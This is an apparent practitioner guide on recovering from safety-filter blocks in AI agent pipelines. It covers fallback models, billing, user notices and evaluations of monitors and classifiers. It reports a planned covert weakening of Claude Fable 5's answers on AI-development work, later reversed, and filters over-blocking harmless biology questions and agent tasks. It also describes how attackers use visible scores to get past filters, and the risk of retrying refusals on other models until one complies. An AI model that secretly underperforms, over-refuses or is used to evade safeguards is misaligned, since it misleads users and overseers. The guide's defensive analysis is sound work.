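Suppose the employee tells her assistant, "Email Tom, Priya's new manager, and suggest a handover meeting on Thursday at ten. Attach Priya's personnel file. Then book a room." The assistant, which runs on Claude Fable 5, sends Tom the email without the file. It starts to explain, "I've emailed Tom about Thursday. I haven't attached Priya's personnel file, because it includes her med", and an output filter stops it there. The assistant hasn't booked the room yet.

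If the employee sees "Something went wrong. Please try again", she will probably try again, and Tom may get two emails. The pipeline should do this instead:

1. Stop any tool call that is unfinished or waiting to start.
2. Record what the agent has done.
3. Take the blocked turn out of the conversation and keep it in a restricted log.
4. Decide whether to end the run, ask a person or use a fallback model.
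5. Tell the user what the agent did, what it declined and what remains.

The pipeline should stop first, because a tool call that the filter cut short is unsafe to run. If a tool is already running, such as a request to a mail server, the pipeline should wait for the server's reply and record it, because cancelling the request may not stop the email.

For this run, the record could look like this:

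```json
{
  "done": [
    {"action": "email to Tom", "message_id": "msg-204", "status": "sent"}
  ],
  "declined": [
    {"action": "attach personnel file", "reason": "private_data"}
  ],
  "not_started": ["book room"],
  "block": {
    "model": "claude-fable-5",
    "category": "general_harms",
    "partial_output": true
  }
}
```

The "done" entry should come from the mail tool's confirmation. The model's sentence, "I've emailed Tom", is weaker evidence because the model can write it even if the email failed to send.

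To support the "declined" entry, the pipeline can require the model to report a decision to decline as a short code, through a tool, before it writes any explanation. The decision is then on record when the filter stops the text. Without the code, the pipeline's records show only that the email had no attachment, and the pipeline should report only that to the employee.

To take out the blocked turn, the pipeline may have to remove more than the broken answer. If the agent opened the personnel file, the file's text is also in the history and may have triggered the filter. The pipeline can replace both with the record, which shows the model that the email has been sent and the room still needs booking.

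The record shouldn't contain a reworded request for the file. The reset is meant to let the agent finish the rest of the job without attempting the declined step again. The pipeline can enforce this by withdrawing the agent's access to the file until the run ends.

In this case the agent can carry on, because booking a room doesn't depend on the file. The application can explain the refusal without another model by turning the code "private_data" into a prepared sentence. If the employee had also asked for a summary of the file in the meeting invitation, that step would depend on the declined one. The pipeline would then have to leave the summary out or ask for approval from someone with authority over the file, such as a member of the HR team, because the employee can't give herself permission.

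At the end she might read: "I've emailed Tom to suggest Thursday at ten, and booked Room 4. I didn't attach Priya's personnel file because it's private. HR can tell you who may see it."

### Three ways to retry

Sometimes the blocked step is harmless and the job can't continue without it. For example, an agent that checks a company's own software for weaknesses may set off a broad cyber filter. The developer can send the request to the same model again, or have either the provider or their own program pass it to a fallback model.

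| | Same model again | Provider-run fallback | Client-run fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the retry | The pipeline | Anthropic's API, inside the same call | The developer's program, in a new call |
| What triggers it | Whatever the developer chooses | A classifier block only | The stop reason "refusal" |
| Likely result | Another refusal | An answer from the fallback model, or its refusal | An answer from the fallback model, or its refusal |
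| Main risk for an agent | Repeated blocks, and penalties from some providers | Later steps move to a less capable model | Some requests go out without the fallback |

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) notes that resending a request to the same model usually brings another refusal. Resending can work when a filter's decisions vary, as with the incident report that Azure blocked on about 60% of attempts. But a pass on the third attempt doesn't show that the first two blocks were mistakes, and an agent that repeats a whole step may repeat actions it has already taken.

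To use provider-run fallback, the developer adds a setting to each request. With the value "default", Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the category of the block. If Anthropic recommends no model for that category, the refusal stands. The developer can also name up to three models, which the API tries in order. The feature was still in beta in November 2026, and it doesn't cover bulk processing or the small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

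Client-run fallback works on any platform. Anthropic supplies a component for its programming toolkits that detects a refusal, calls the next model on the developer's list and uses the model that accepted the request for later turns. Developers can also write the retry themselves.

Both kinds of fallback are easy to configure incompletely. Retry buttons, error handlers and background jobs often build their own requests, which may omit the setting. The setting also doesn't carry over to model calls inside a tool, so a subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts) needs its own. According to Bricken and colleagues, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model, so agents on the same job can end up using two different models. Anthropic also advises developers to limit retries per request instead of per turn, because a main agent and its subagents can each receive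 a refusal in the same turn.

### What the fallback model receives

If the employee's assistant had used provider-run fallback with Claude Opus 4.8, the result would have depended on whether the answer was streaming.

When the response is streamed, Opus 4.8 receives the conversation and the text Fable 5 had already written, and continues from there. It could finish the sentence that broke off at "her med", so that the employee gets a complete refusal. However, it receives only the text of the interrupted answer, not Fable 5's reasoning, so it may give a different reason for withholding the file.

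Without streaming, the API drops the partial answer and Opus 4.8 starts over. Because it doesn't receive the words "I haven't attached Priya's personnel file", it might attach the file, and the fallback would then have reversed a correct refusal. This is a good reason to put the permission check in the tool that attaches files, where it applies to every model.

Anthropic marks the switch in the response with a short entry that lists the model that declined, the model that took over and the policy category of the refusal. For the employee's request, the entry would list Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and "general_harms".

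The pipeline has to send this marker back in the same place on the next turn. The API uses its position to check the reasoning blocks on either side, and rejects a request that includes reasoning from both sides if the marker is missing or moved. Anthropic tells developers to keep the text that came before the marker and drop the reasoning. A call to one of Anthropic's own server tools, such as web search, stays only if its result is also included.

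Older code may not expect the marker. In June, Bricken and colleagues described streamed responses as having no marker if the switch to another model came before any output. By November, Anthropic's documentation placed a marker at the start of such responses. UK AISI still says that the API doesn't report the category of a declined attempt when a fallback model answers, although Anthropic's current format includes it. An auditor should therefore check a raw response from the API version the product uses.

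The API keeps a record of the switch for about an hour so that the developer doesn't keep paying for a block that would probably recur on every turn. The record contains the name of the model that answered and a hash (a short code computed from the text) of the start of the conversation, but not the messages themselves. The API uses the record only for requests that include the fallback setting.

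Because of this memory, one block affects an agent's unrelated work. After the block over the personnel file, Opus 4.8 would also book the room and handle the employee's other requests in that conversation for the next hour. Anthropic warns, however, that the API may try the original model again at any time, even within the hour. If the blocked text is still in the history, the filter may block that model again, so a job that runs all afternoon could change models several times. Removing the blocked turn changes the hashed text, so the conversation would probably return to Fable 5.

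### Paying for two attempts

Anthropic charges each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. In its sample response, Fable 5 declines a 535-token cyber request before writing anything, and Opus 4.8 then reads 412 tokens and writes 264. The developer pays only for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber blocks that occur before any output. If the block had been for biology, the developer would also have paid for the 535 tokens at Fable 5's rates. When a block occurs partway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the category.

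The rules for which blocks are charged changed during 2026. In June, Bricken and colleagues described blocks before any output as free in every category, so cost estimates from that time may be too low. UK AISI notes that Inspect's cost estimates also leave out charged blocks when a fallback model answers.

When an agent has worked for a long time, processing its conversation history can cost more than generating the new answer. Anthropic can cache the conversation so that the model doesn't have to process all of it again at every step. Each model has its own cache, so the fallback model has to store the whole history after a switch. At the prices Bricken and colleagues gave, storing text for five minutes cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading stored text cost a tenth of the normal price. Storing a history of 100,000 tokens after a switch would therefore cost as much as 125,000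 normal input tokens, while reading it from an existing cache would cost as much as 10,000.

Anthropic refunds the difference through a credit. Provider-run fallback and Anthropic's toolkit component apply it automatically, but a developer who writes the retry has to claim it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that the refusal includes a code, which the program must send back within five minutes with exactly the same conversation and tools. A program therefore can't claim the credit if it has removed the blocked turn or waits ten minutes for a person to approve the switch. The retry still works without the credit and only costs more, so losing the credit is a poor reason to skip either precaution.

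A retry can also repeat work. If one of Anthropic's server tools had already run a web search when the block came, a retry that continues the partial answer won't run the search again. But a program can't continue a partial answer if the request required a fixed output format or forced the model to use a tool. The program then has to give up the credit and run and pay for the search again. Anthropic tells developers to show the caller the cost or the error in this case instead of retrying silently.

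If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API skips it and returns the original refusal, along with the name of a model that the program can call directly. A pipeline with fallback turned on therefore still needs the five steps for handling a block. This is most likely to happen on a busy day, when many blocked requests go to the fallback model at once, so Anthropic advises developers to set that model's rate limit based on the number of refusals they expect.

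Anthropic also recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately, with an alert when the gap between the two counts grows. This may mean that the fallback model is overloaded or that some requests lack the setting. Refusals that the developer wants to keep should have their own count, or they will set off the same alert.

### Ten blocked runs out of 13,500

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides evidence on how often filters stop agents. It tested 12 models on 375 office tasks, three times each, in a simulated company with working mail, finance and records systems. About half the tasks called for an action that the company's records or policies forbade. Each of these was paired with a task that had the same business goal, but in which the records allowed the action.

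The vendors' filters ended 10 of the 13,500 runs, all on forbidden tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the model in four of these runs, Gemini 4 in three, Claude Opus 5.5 in two and Gemini 3.8 Flash in one. In nine of the ten, the filter ended the run at the first call to the model, before the agent had used any tool.

The ten blocks came from three tasks. Eight were on one task about leaking secrets, where the filters blocked Gemini 4 and Sonnet 5.5 in all three rounds and Opus 5.5 in two. The Gemini 3.8 Flash block was on another task about secrets, and the remaining Sonnet 5.5 block was on a task about someone else's records. Anthropic's filter labelled all six of its blocks "cyber". The other families of tasks, which covered payment fraud, unauthorised approvals, callers with false stories and privacy violations, had no blocks.

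Zhao and Lin scored a blocked run on a forbidden task as safe, because a company using the model would get the same result. Removing the ten runs changed no model's safety rank, and Opus 5.5's score only went from 96.3% to 96.2%. The ranks could hardly have moved, because each model had 561 runs on forbidden tasks and at most four of them ended in a block. The stable ranking shows that blocks were rare in this benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the filters judged well.

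The benchmark also doesn't test recovery after a block. Nine of the blocked agents had done nothing that needed recording. Only the Gemini 3.8 Flash run resembles the employee's, in which the agent had already used its tools. No permitted tasks were blocked, which is reassuring for similar office work, but an agent that reviews code for security flaws or summarises biology papers could be blocked often on permitted tasks.

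It matters to an auditor that Zhao and Lin counted every blocked run as one in which the agent noticed the task's risk, although in nine of them the filter acted before the model had answered. In a follow-up study, they also found seven refusals that still disclosed protected content. So when a filter blocks an explanation, the application shouldn't fetch the text from the log and show it to the user on the assumption that the filter was wrong.

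### Looking for a model that agrees

One objection to fallback is that when one model's safeguards block a request, sending it to another model seems like searching for one that will comply. An older Anthropic support page gave readers reason to suspect this. It suggested sending requests blocked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the earlier Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures" and might process them.

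Anthropic now gives a better reason, which is that it sets the safeguards for each model and policy category according to what the model can do. A block on Fable 5 can therefore mean that the model is too capable to answer safely, while a weaker one would give an attacker little help. Anthropic says it sends blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8.

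Anthropic says biology requests to Opus 5 don't fall back to another model, because Opus 5 isn't capable enough at long research tasks to need stricter safeguards than Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so some of its biology requests fall back to Opus 5. Attempts to extract either model's private reasoning don't fall back to another model. The fallback models have their own safeguards and can also refuse.

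This is a good answer where the danger depends on the model's ability. Someone with an ordinary question about toxicology can get help from Opus 5, and an attacker doesn't get Fable 5's skill. Anthropic benefits too, since Bricken and colleagues say the arrangement let it release Fable 5's other abilities sooner. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic applies the default routing on its own servers and doesn't publish each model's default in its API's model list.

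The argument fails for Priya's personnel file. Attaching a file takes no special ability, and the leak would be just as bad if the weakest model did it. The decision should depend on whether the employee has permission, and switching models doesn't change that.

It also fails when the model has declined. Opus 5.5 took a forbidden action in 3.7% of Zhao and Lin's runs on forbidden tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 6.2%. A pipeline could give each task to Opus 5.5 and pass every refusal to Sonnet 5.5. If the two models made mistakes independently, one of them would take the forbidden action in about 9.7% of runs (1 − 0.963 × 0.938). They probably fail on some of the same tasks, which would lower the figure, but not below Sonnet 5.5's 6.2%. Each model added to the chain is another that might take the forbidden action.

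Provider-run fallback avoids this because only a classifier block triggers it. Client-run fallback may not, because on Fable 5 the model's own refusals can have the same stop reason as the classifier's. Bricken and colleagues say the category shows which classifier acted, so a developer can limit retries to refusals with a named category. Some classifier blocks have no category, so this rule would leave a few harmless requests unanswered, but for an agent that can send email and move files, that is better than retrying requests the model itself refused.

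A refusal should therefore stand in any of these cases:

- The model itself declined.
- The reason is permission, consent or privacy.
- The provider recommends no fallback for the category.
- The fallback model has declined as well.

If the pipeline can't determine whether one of these applies, it can pause so a person can decide. Similarly, when a message is flagged, Anthropic's apps pause the conversation for users who have turned off automatic switching and let them choose whether to send the message to a less capable model. For the personnel file, someone who is allowed to see it should make that decision.

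## What to tell the user

After a block, the application usually has to explain what happened, because the model's own words are missing or unsafe to show. "Something went wrong" is easy to write and gives the user almost nothing to act on. A useful message covers five points, as far as the application knows them:

- The assistant did not complete the request, or completed only part of it.
- The assistant declined, or an automatic check stopped its answer.
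- The assistant had already done certain things, such as sending an email.
- Asking again may help, or it won't.
- Help is available elsewhere, for example from the HR team, another model or an emergency service.

The most important thing to tell the user is that the request wasn't completed, because a user who sees a blank or a fragment may assume that the job is done. Whether the assistant declined or a filter stopped the response affects what the user does next. If the assistant declined, more context might change its answer. If a filter made a mistake, the user can report it. On Claude Fable 5, both kinds of refusal can have the same stop reason, so the application may be unable to distinguish them. It can then display "The assistant couldn't complete this request", which is true in both cases.

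Whether the assistant should suggest retrying depends on what stopped the reply. A network fault may clear in a minute, but a privacy rule will still apply on the next attempt. After a classifier block, a new conversation may work even if the old one keeps failing. "Please try again" is therefore bad advice after most blocks, and it can harm an honest user if the provider penalises repeated risky requests.

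The message should also come from the application, not the assistant. "I've decided not to answer this" is false if a filter stopped the request before it reached the model.

### Three messages rewritten

The situations and messages in this table are invented.

| Situation | Bad message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks what mitochondria do, and a biology filter blocks the answer | A blank | "An automatic safety check stopped this answer. These checks sometimes stop ordinary biology questions, so this doesn't mean you've broken a rule. You can ask another model or report a mistake." |
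| An employee asks for Priya's home address, the model declines, and a filter removes the refusal | "An unknown error occurred." | "The assistant can't give out colleagues' home addresses, and asking again won't change that. The HR team can post a card for you." |
| Someone in the United States writes that they don't want to live any more, and a self-harm filter blocks the reply | "Your message violates our usage policy." | "If you might hurt yourself, or already have, please call 911 now. You can call or text 988 at any time to talk to someone. The assistant's reply didn't come through, but you did nothing wrong by writing this." |

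The notice shown to the student doesn't say that the question was harmless, because the application can't determine that. Someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen would get the same notice, and "this doesn't mean you've broken a rule" is accurate for both.

The privacy message doesn't mention the filter because the model had declined correctly, and a notice about an automatic check might lead the employee to think she could appeal and get the address. The application can write this message only if it has a record of the reason, such as the "private_data" code, or has checked her permission itself. Otherwise, it should use the more general "couldn't complete this request".

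The crisis message puts help first and the explanation last. It doesn't accuse the user, because an accusation could discourage someone in crisis from telling anyone else. The first sentence begins with "if" because the filter may have reacted to a student's essay on suicide prevention, and the message has to make sense to that student too.

The application itself should store the crisis message and show it without sending it through the output filter, which might block it for the same words. It also shouldn't add "You can keep writing here" unless that is true, because the next reply may fail too if the blocked message stays in the conversation.

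### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of a refusal

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic trains the model on it. It lists several things Claude should do by default, whatever it is told by the operator, the business that builds a product on Claude. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. When someone's life is at risk, it should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information.

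For example, an airline might instruct its assistant not to discuss the weather. Claude can follow that instruction without knowing the reason, but a customer who asks about the weather should learn that the assistant can't discuss it.

Claude can therefore keep its reasons private but not the fact that it is declining. If it does only part of a task, it should make clear where it is holding back. Askell and Carlsmith call this being a "transparent conscientious objector". They contrast it with deliberately giving a worse answer while implying it is Claude's best. They also don't want Claude to lecture people or assume bad intent without cause.

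OpenAI publishes a similar document for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 edition says that a model that can't follow an instruction should be explicit about this and then try to follow the rest. If it has no way to proceed, it should refuse. The rule has an exception for confidential information, such as a developer's private instructions.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three other relevant changes. In September 2025, OpenAI adopted "safe completion" as its refusal style, in which the model helps as far as it safely can, and added a principle that agents should disclose irreversible actions. In August 2026, it added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

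The companies differ on emergencies. OpenAI commits to giving users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It encourages developers who use its API to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. Anthropic's default also applies to Claude in other companies' products, and those companies can't turn it off.

Both documents describe what the model should write, so neither can guarantee that the information reaches the user. An operator can't instruct Claude to withhold an emergency number, but the operator's output filter can delete the number after Claude writes it.

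ChatGPT's design had the same weakness in August 2025. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. It described this as "built into model behavior". Classifiers also blocked answers that went against the model's safety training. If a classifier blocked a supportive answer by mistake, the referral would disappear with it unless the application supplied another. OpenAI didn't explain what the user would see in that case.

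This table shows what the application has to take over when a filter removes the model's words.

| What the model should do | What a filter can do to it | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is declining | Remove the refusal | State that the assistant didn't complete the request |
| Make a partial answer recognisable as partial | Delete the sentence about what is missing | Label what is left, or discard it |
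| Carry out the rest of the task | End the whole answer | List what remains and offer to continue |
| Disclose what it has already done | Block the final report | List the actions from the tools' own records |
| Give emergency information | Block an answer that mentions the danger | Show a stored emergency message |
| Avoid assuming bad intent | Replace the answer with an accusation | Use neutral wording |

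Users may need emergency information in cases other than self-harm. The user in the chlorine example, for instance, may already be in danger. The application can't detect this, but it can add one sentence to every notice about dangerous substances: "If anyone has breathed in or swallowed something harmful, move to fresh air and call emergency services." Most readers won't need it, but reading it takes only a few seconds.

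Unlike the model's replies, a stored message also stays the same however long the conversation gets. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. But the application still needs a signal to show the stored message, and a model whose behavior has drifted may not trigger one.

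### The safeguard Fable 5's users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. On page 13 of 319, the card describes a new restriction on the model's help with developing advanced AI models. The passage, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, gives examples of restricted work, such as building the systems that train a model and designing the chips it runs on.

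Fable 5's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity switched users to another model and notified them. For AI development, Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively, and the restriction would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Objections began within hours, and Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* quoted several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in this underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quoted a similar complaint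 from Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect: "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

Lambert complained about the secrecy, which a visible refusal would largely fix. Howard and Brown also complained about who gets to do the research, which a clear message wouldn't change. Secrecy also meant that if Fable 5 did badly on an AI research task, outside testers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had acted.

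The plan also clashed with Anthropic's constitution, which says Claude shouldn't give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it is doing its best. Users of Fable 5 would have received such answers.

Anthropic reversed the plan late on 10 June, apologising and saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It would now send flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user each time, and the API would give developers a reason. A changelog dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that it had replaced its description of the original safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

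A system card does little to inform users, as some of the coverage shows. The model's 319-page system card disclosed the restriction, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* claimed that the model's documentation hadn't. A reporter could miss the disclosure, and a user looking at a weak answer would have had no reason to search the card for an explanation.

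### Blocked questions about school biology

Fable 5's visible filters had a different fault. They stopped ordinary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" on 10 June and was moved to a less capable one. When the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

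Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after a US government export control order on 12 June. More complaints followed when it returned around the start of July. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, described screenshots in which the model wouldn't explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or list ten unanswered questions in cancer research. It gave a basic answer to a question about mitochondria, along with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the question.

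Screenshots can show that a filter makes mistakes but not how often. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a switch to another model. A handful of angry posts can't confirm or refute that figure, because even 1% of a popular model's sessions would include many harmless questions.

The reversal also didn't cause the biology blocks. An Anthropic spokesperson had warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. But the biology safeguard had been visible from the first day, and the protein question failed before Anthropic announced the change.

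Fable 5's notice handled these mistakes reasonably well. It said that the safeguards were broad and "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work", which directs suspicion at the filter rather than the user. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist whose cancer question had failed, wasn't satisfied and announced that he was giving up on the model. A clear notice doesn't answer the user's question, but this one let people document the errors in public. If the biology filter had weakened answers invisibly, a student could have received a poor explanation of mitochondria and believed it.

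Such notices will be needed for some time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for that model too.

### What OpenAI tells people about a safety check

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, says that a notice about an extra check "does not by itself mean" that OpenAI has found a violation. The answer may simply take longer and then continue.

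An application that uses automatic safety checks needs two messages. While a check is running, it can say, "This answer is taking longer because of an automatic safety check. You don't need to do anything." If the answer doesn't arrive, the application should replace this with a message saying that it won't, so the user doesn't keep waiting.

When content can't be shown, OpenAI suggests reading its usage policies and, if the request is allowed, trying again with a narrower scope. For instance, a user asking about cybersecurity can focus on fixing a weakness and leave out details of how to exploit it. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed and doesn't guarantee an answer.

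This advice is honest, but an application shouldn't turn it into a "Retry" button. The button would send the same request again, which isn't what OpenAI recommends. A better button would let the user edit their original text.

OpenAI asks people reporting a mistake for details such as the exact message, the model, the time and time zone, and the request ID. Most people using a company's assistant won't have a request ID. The application can include a short reference code in the notice, such as "Reference: 7K2F", and store the full ID next to it in the log. The employee then doesn't have to describe a sensitive request to the help desk.

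The message should also make clear whether a restriction applies to one request or to the whole account, because rewording a question won't help someone whose account is restricted. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, affected users could regain full access by joining a programme that verifies users' identities. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, which would make trying a narrower request better advice.

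### How much to explain

The best argument for saying less is the one Anthropic gave for its original plan. In the statement Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. Invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

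An attacker who can see each block can keep changing the wording until an attempt gets through. To stop that, the filter has to catch the variations too, and a filter that broad will also catch more harmless text. Showing users each block may therefore lead to more blocks for honest users.

But false positives would harm users more if they were hidden. A user who is told about one knows to look elsewhere for an answer, while a user who isn't told may build something on bad advice. Users also can't report an error they don't know about, so outsiders couldn't have checked Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives.

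The argument also gives little support to vague messages, because it applies only to restrictions that the attacker can't detect at all. An attacker who sees "An unknown error occurred" still learns that the attempt failed, especially if the message appears every time they ask about the same subject. An honest user, who asks once, is much more likely to mistake it for a software fault.

Some details help an attacker. Suppose the notice included the filter's score and the threshold for a block was 0.50. An attacker who tries three wordings of a request and sees the score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 to 0.60 knows the changes are working, although all three attempts failed. Without the score, the three failures look the same. The phrase that triggered the filter would be just as useful, since the attacker could replace it. Scores, thresholds and matched phrases should therefore stay in a restricted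 log.

A broad category reveals much less. Someone who asked how to break into a server learns little from "a cybersecurity check stopped this answer", but a category would help the student who asked about mitochondria see that the filter had misclassified an ordinary question as risky biology. Anthropic already gives developers a broad policy category for most classifier blocks, so an application can often include it in its notice at little risk.

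The application should replace the filter's category label with a neutral message, such as "An automatic content check stopped this answer." A label such as "Sexual (medium)" could embarrass a user who only wanted help with French, particularly if a colleague can see the screen. "An automatic check mistook something in this answer for unsuitable content" would be kinder, but it would be false if the filter was right.

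Privacy is the main exception to naming a category, because a notice about personal data can reveal that a record exists.

### Testing the wording on users

Anthropic's statements and OpenAI's help page give reasons for the companies' notices but no data on how well people understand them. The public reaction to Fable 5 is a poor substitute for that data, because most of the critics reporters quoted were researchers or developers, who know what a fallback model is. An office worker may not, and people who were only confused by a notice are less likely to post about it.

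A company can run a small test of its own. For example, it could show 50 employees the current message and 50 others the new one, both after the same imaginary request, and ask:

1. Did the assistant do what you asked?
2. Would asking again help?
3. Does the message mean that you broke a rule?
4. What would you do next?

Groups of this size would show a large improvement clearly, but not a small one. If 40% answered the second question correctly with the old message and 70% with the new one, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so it probably wouldn't be due to chance. A rise from 60% to 70% would be only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

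After launch, the company can count how often people repeat a blocked request. If repeats fall, people may have understood the message, or they may have given up. For privacy refusals, counting how many people then contact HR would help tell which.

Clinicians or crisis line staff can review the wording of a crisis message, which a company shouldn't test on people in distress. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. A smaller company can't match that, but it can ask one local crisis service to read a three-sentence message, and it can regularly check that every phone number in the message still works.

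## Choosing and testing a set of filters

A clear notice limits the damage after a block, but a developer can also choose filters that block fewer refusals. Most large services combine several safeguards. Anthropic, for example, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for Fable 5.

### When a second filter helps

Using several filters helps because one can catch what another misses. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If a second filter also misses 10%, independently of the first, only 1% get past both. If the two filters miss the same requests, 10% still get through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety in general, arguing that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different cases from the others, even if it fails more often.

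Filters built on the same model are likely to miss the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises this problem for software that AI models write, defend and test. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so buying filters from two vendors may not prevent this.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the overlap between what monitors flag and what the model refuses. He took 647 harmful requests and worded each in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing what it asked for. He tested seven monitors with the model Gemma-4-31B. Four were guard models that read only the request, and three used Gemma's hidden states. He set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

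Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best single monitor missed 153 of these requests and the best pair missed 108. The pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts in total, close to the maximum of 2%, so the two monitors' false positives hardly overlapped. When Karne let the best monitor flag 1.8% on its own, it missed 116, so adding the second monitor caught only eight more. All seven monitors together, held to a total of 1%, missed 184, more than the best one alone.

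The monitors were also best at catching requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. When the requests were worded bluntly, Gemma refused 635 and answered 12 at least once in eight attempts. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the refused requests and 75% of the answered ones. As an input filter, it would have replaced about 630 refusals with block notices to stop answers to nine requests. A filter could have helped more with the indirect requests, which Gemma often answered, but Qwen3Guard caught only 26% of the ones Gemma answered.

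An extra layer can also make an agent refuse more legitimate work. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a harness, a set of instructions and checks around an existing model. On a Claude Haiku model, the harness stopped every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the agent reads), while 14% succeeded without it. But the model refused 61.5% of harmless agent tasks, up from 42.3%. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness reduced successful injections from 18% to 10%, but successful harmful requests rose from zero to 3.3%. Simply marking outside content as data matched or beat every version of the harness on the overall rate of unsafe results.

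### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains some of its filters on synthetic examples written to fit a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. (*Claude's Constitution* is a different document.) *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of these filters, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

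The oldest version of these filters has one classifier that reads the request and another that reads the answer without the request. The next has a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then reads it together with the answer as the model writes. This takes more compute, so the later versions are *cascades*, in which a check that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that needs more. In the newest version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's hidden states.

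| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious breaches found by testers | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers counted a method as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The newest version had the lowest breach rate, but it had only one breach, which is too few to rank it with confidence. Even at the oldest version's rate, testers would have found one breach or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. It is much clearer that the newest version saves computation. It uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier because the probe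 reuses numbers the model has already computed.

In a month of real traffic, the version that used the least compute flagged 500 requests per million, while the cascade with a small classifier flagged 360. These figures include correct flags, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake must be lower.

Two features of the newest version should make it less likely to block refusals. The classifier sees the request and the answer together, so it can learn that "I can't explain how to make chlorine gas" is a refusal. The training also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to cause a block. But the classifier checks the request first, so it can still block the chlorine question before the model declines it. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figures for refusals.

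One study found that a probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers, probably because their errors were less alike. Karne paired probes with guard models and gained very little. The two studies used different models, topics and training data, so a developer shouldn't assume that either result will apply to their own filters. They can test a pair of filters by running both on the same labelled examples and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

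Anthropic can also change how much harmless text a filter blocks. It blocks what it calls a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to be more certain of stopping the dangerous ones. Fable 5 had a larger margin than earlier models, and at launch its filters blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85%.

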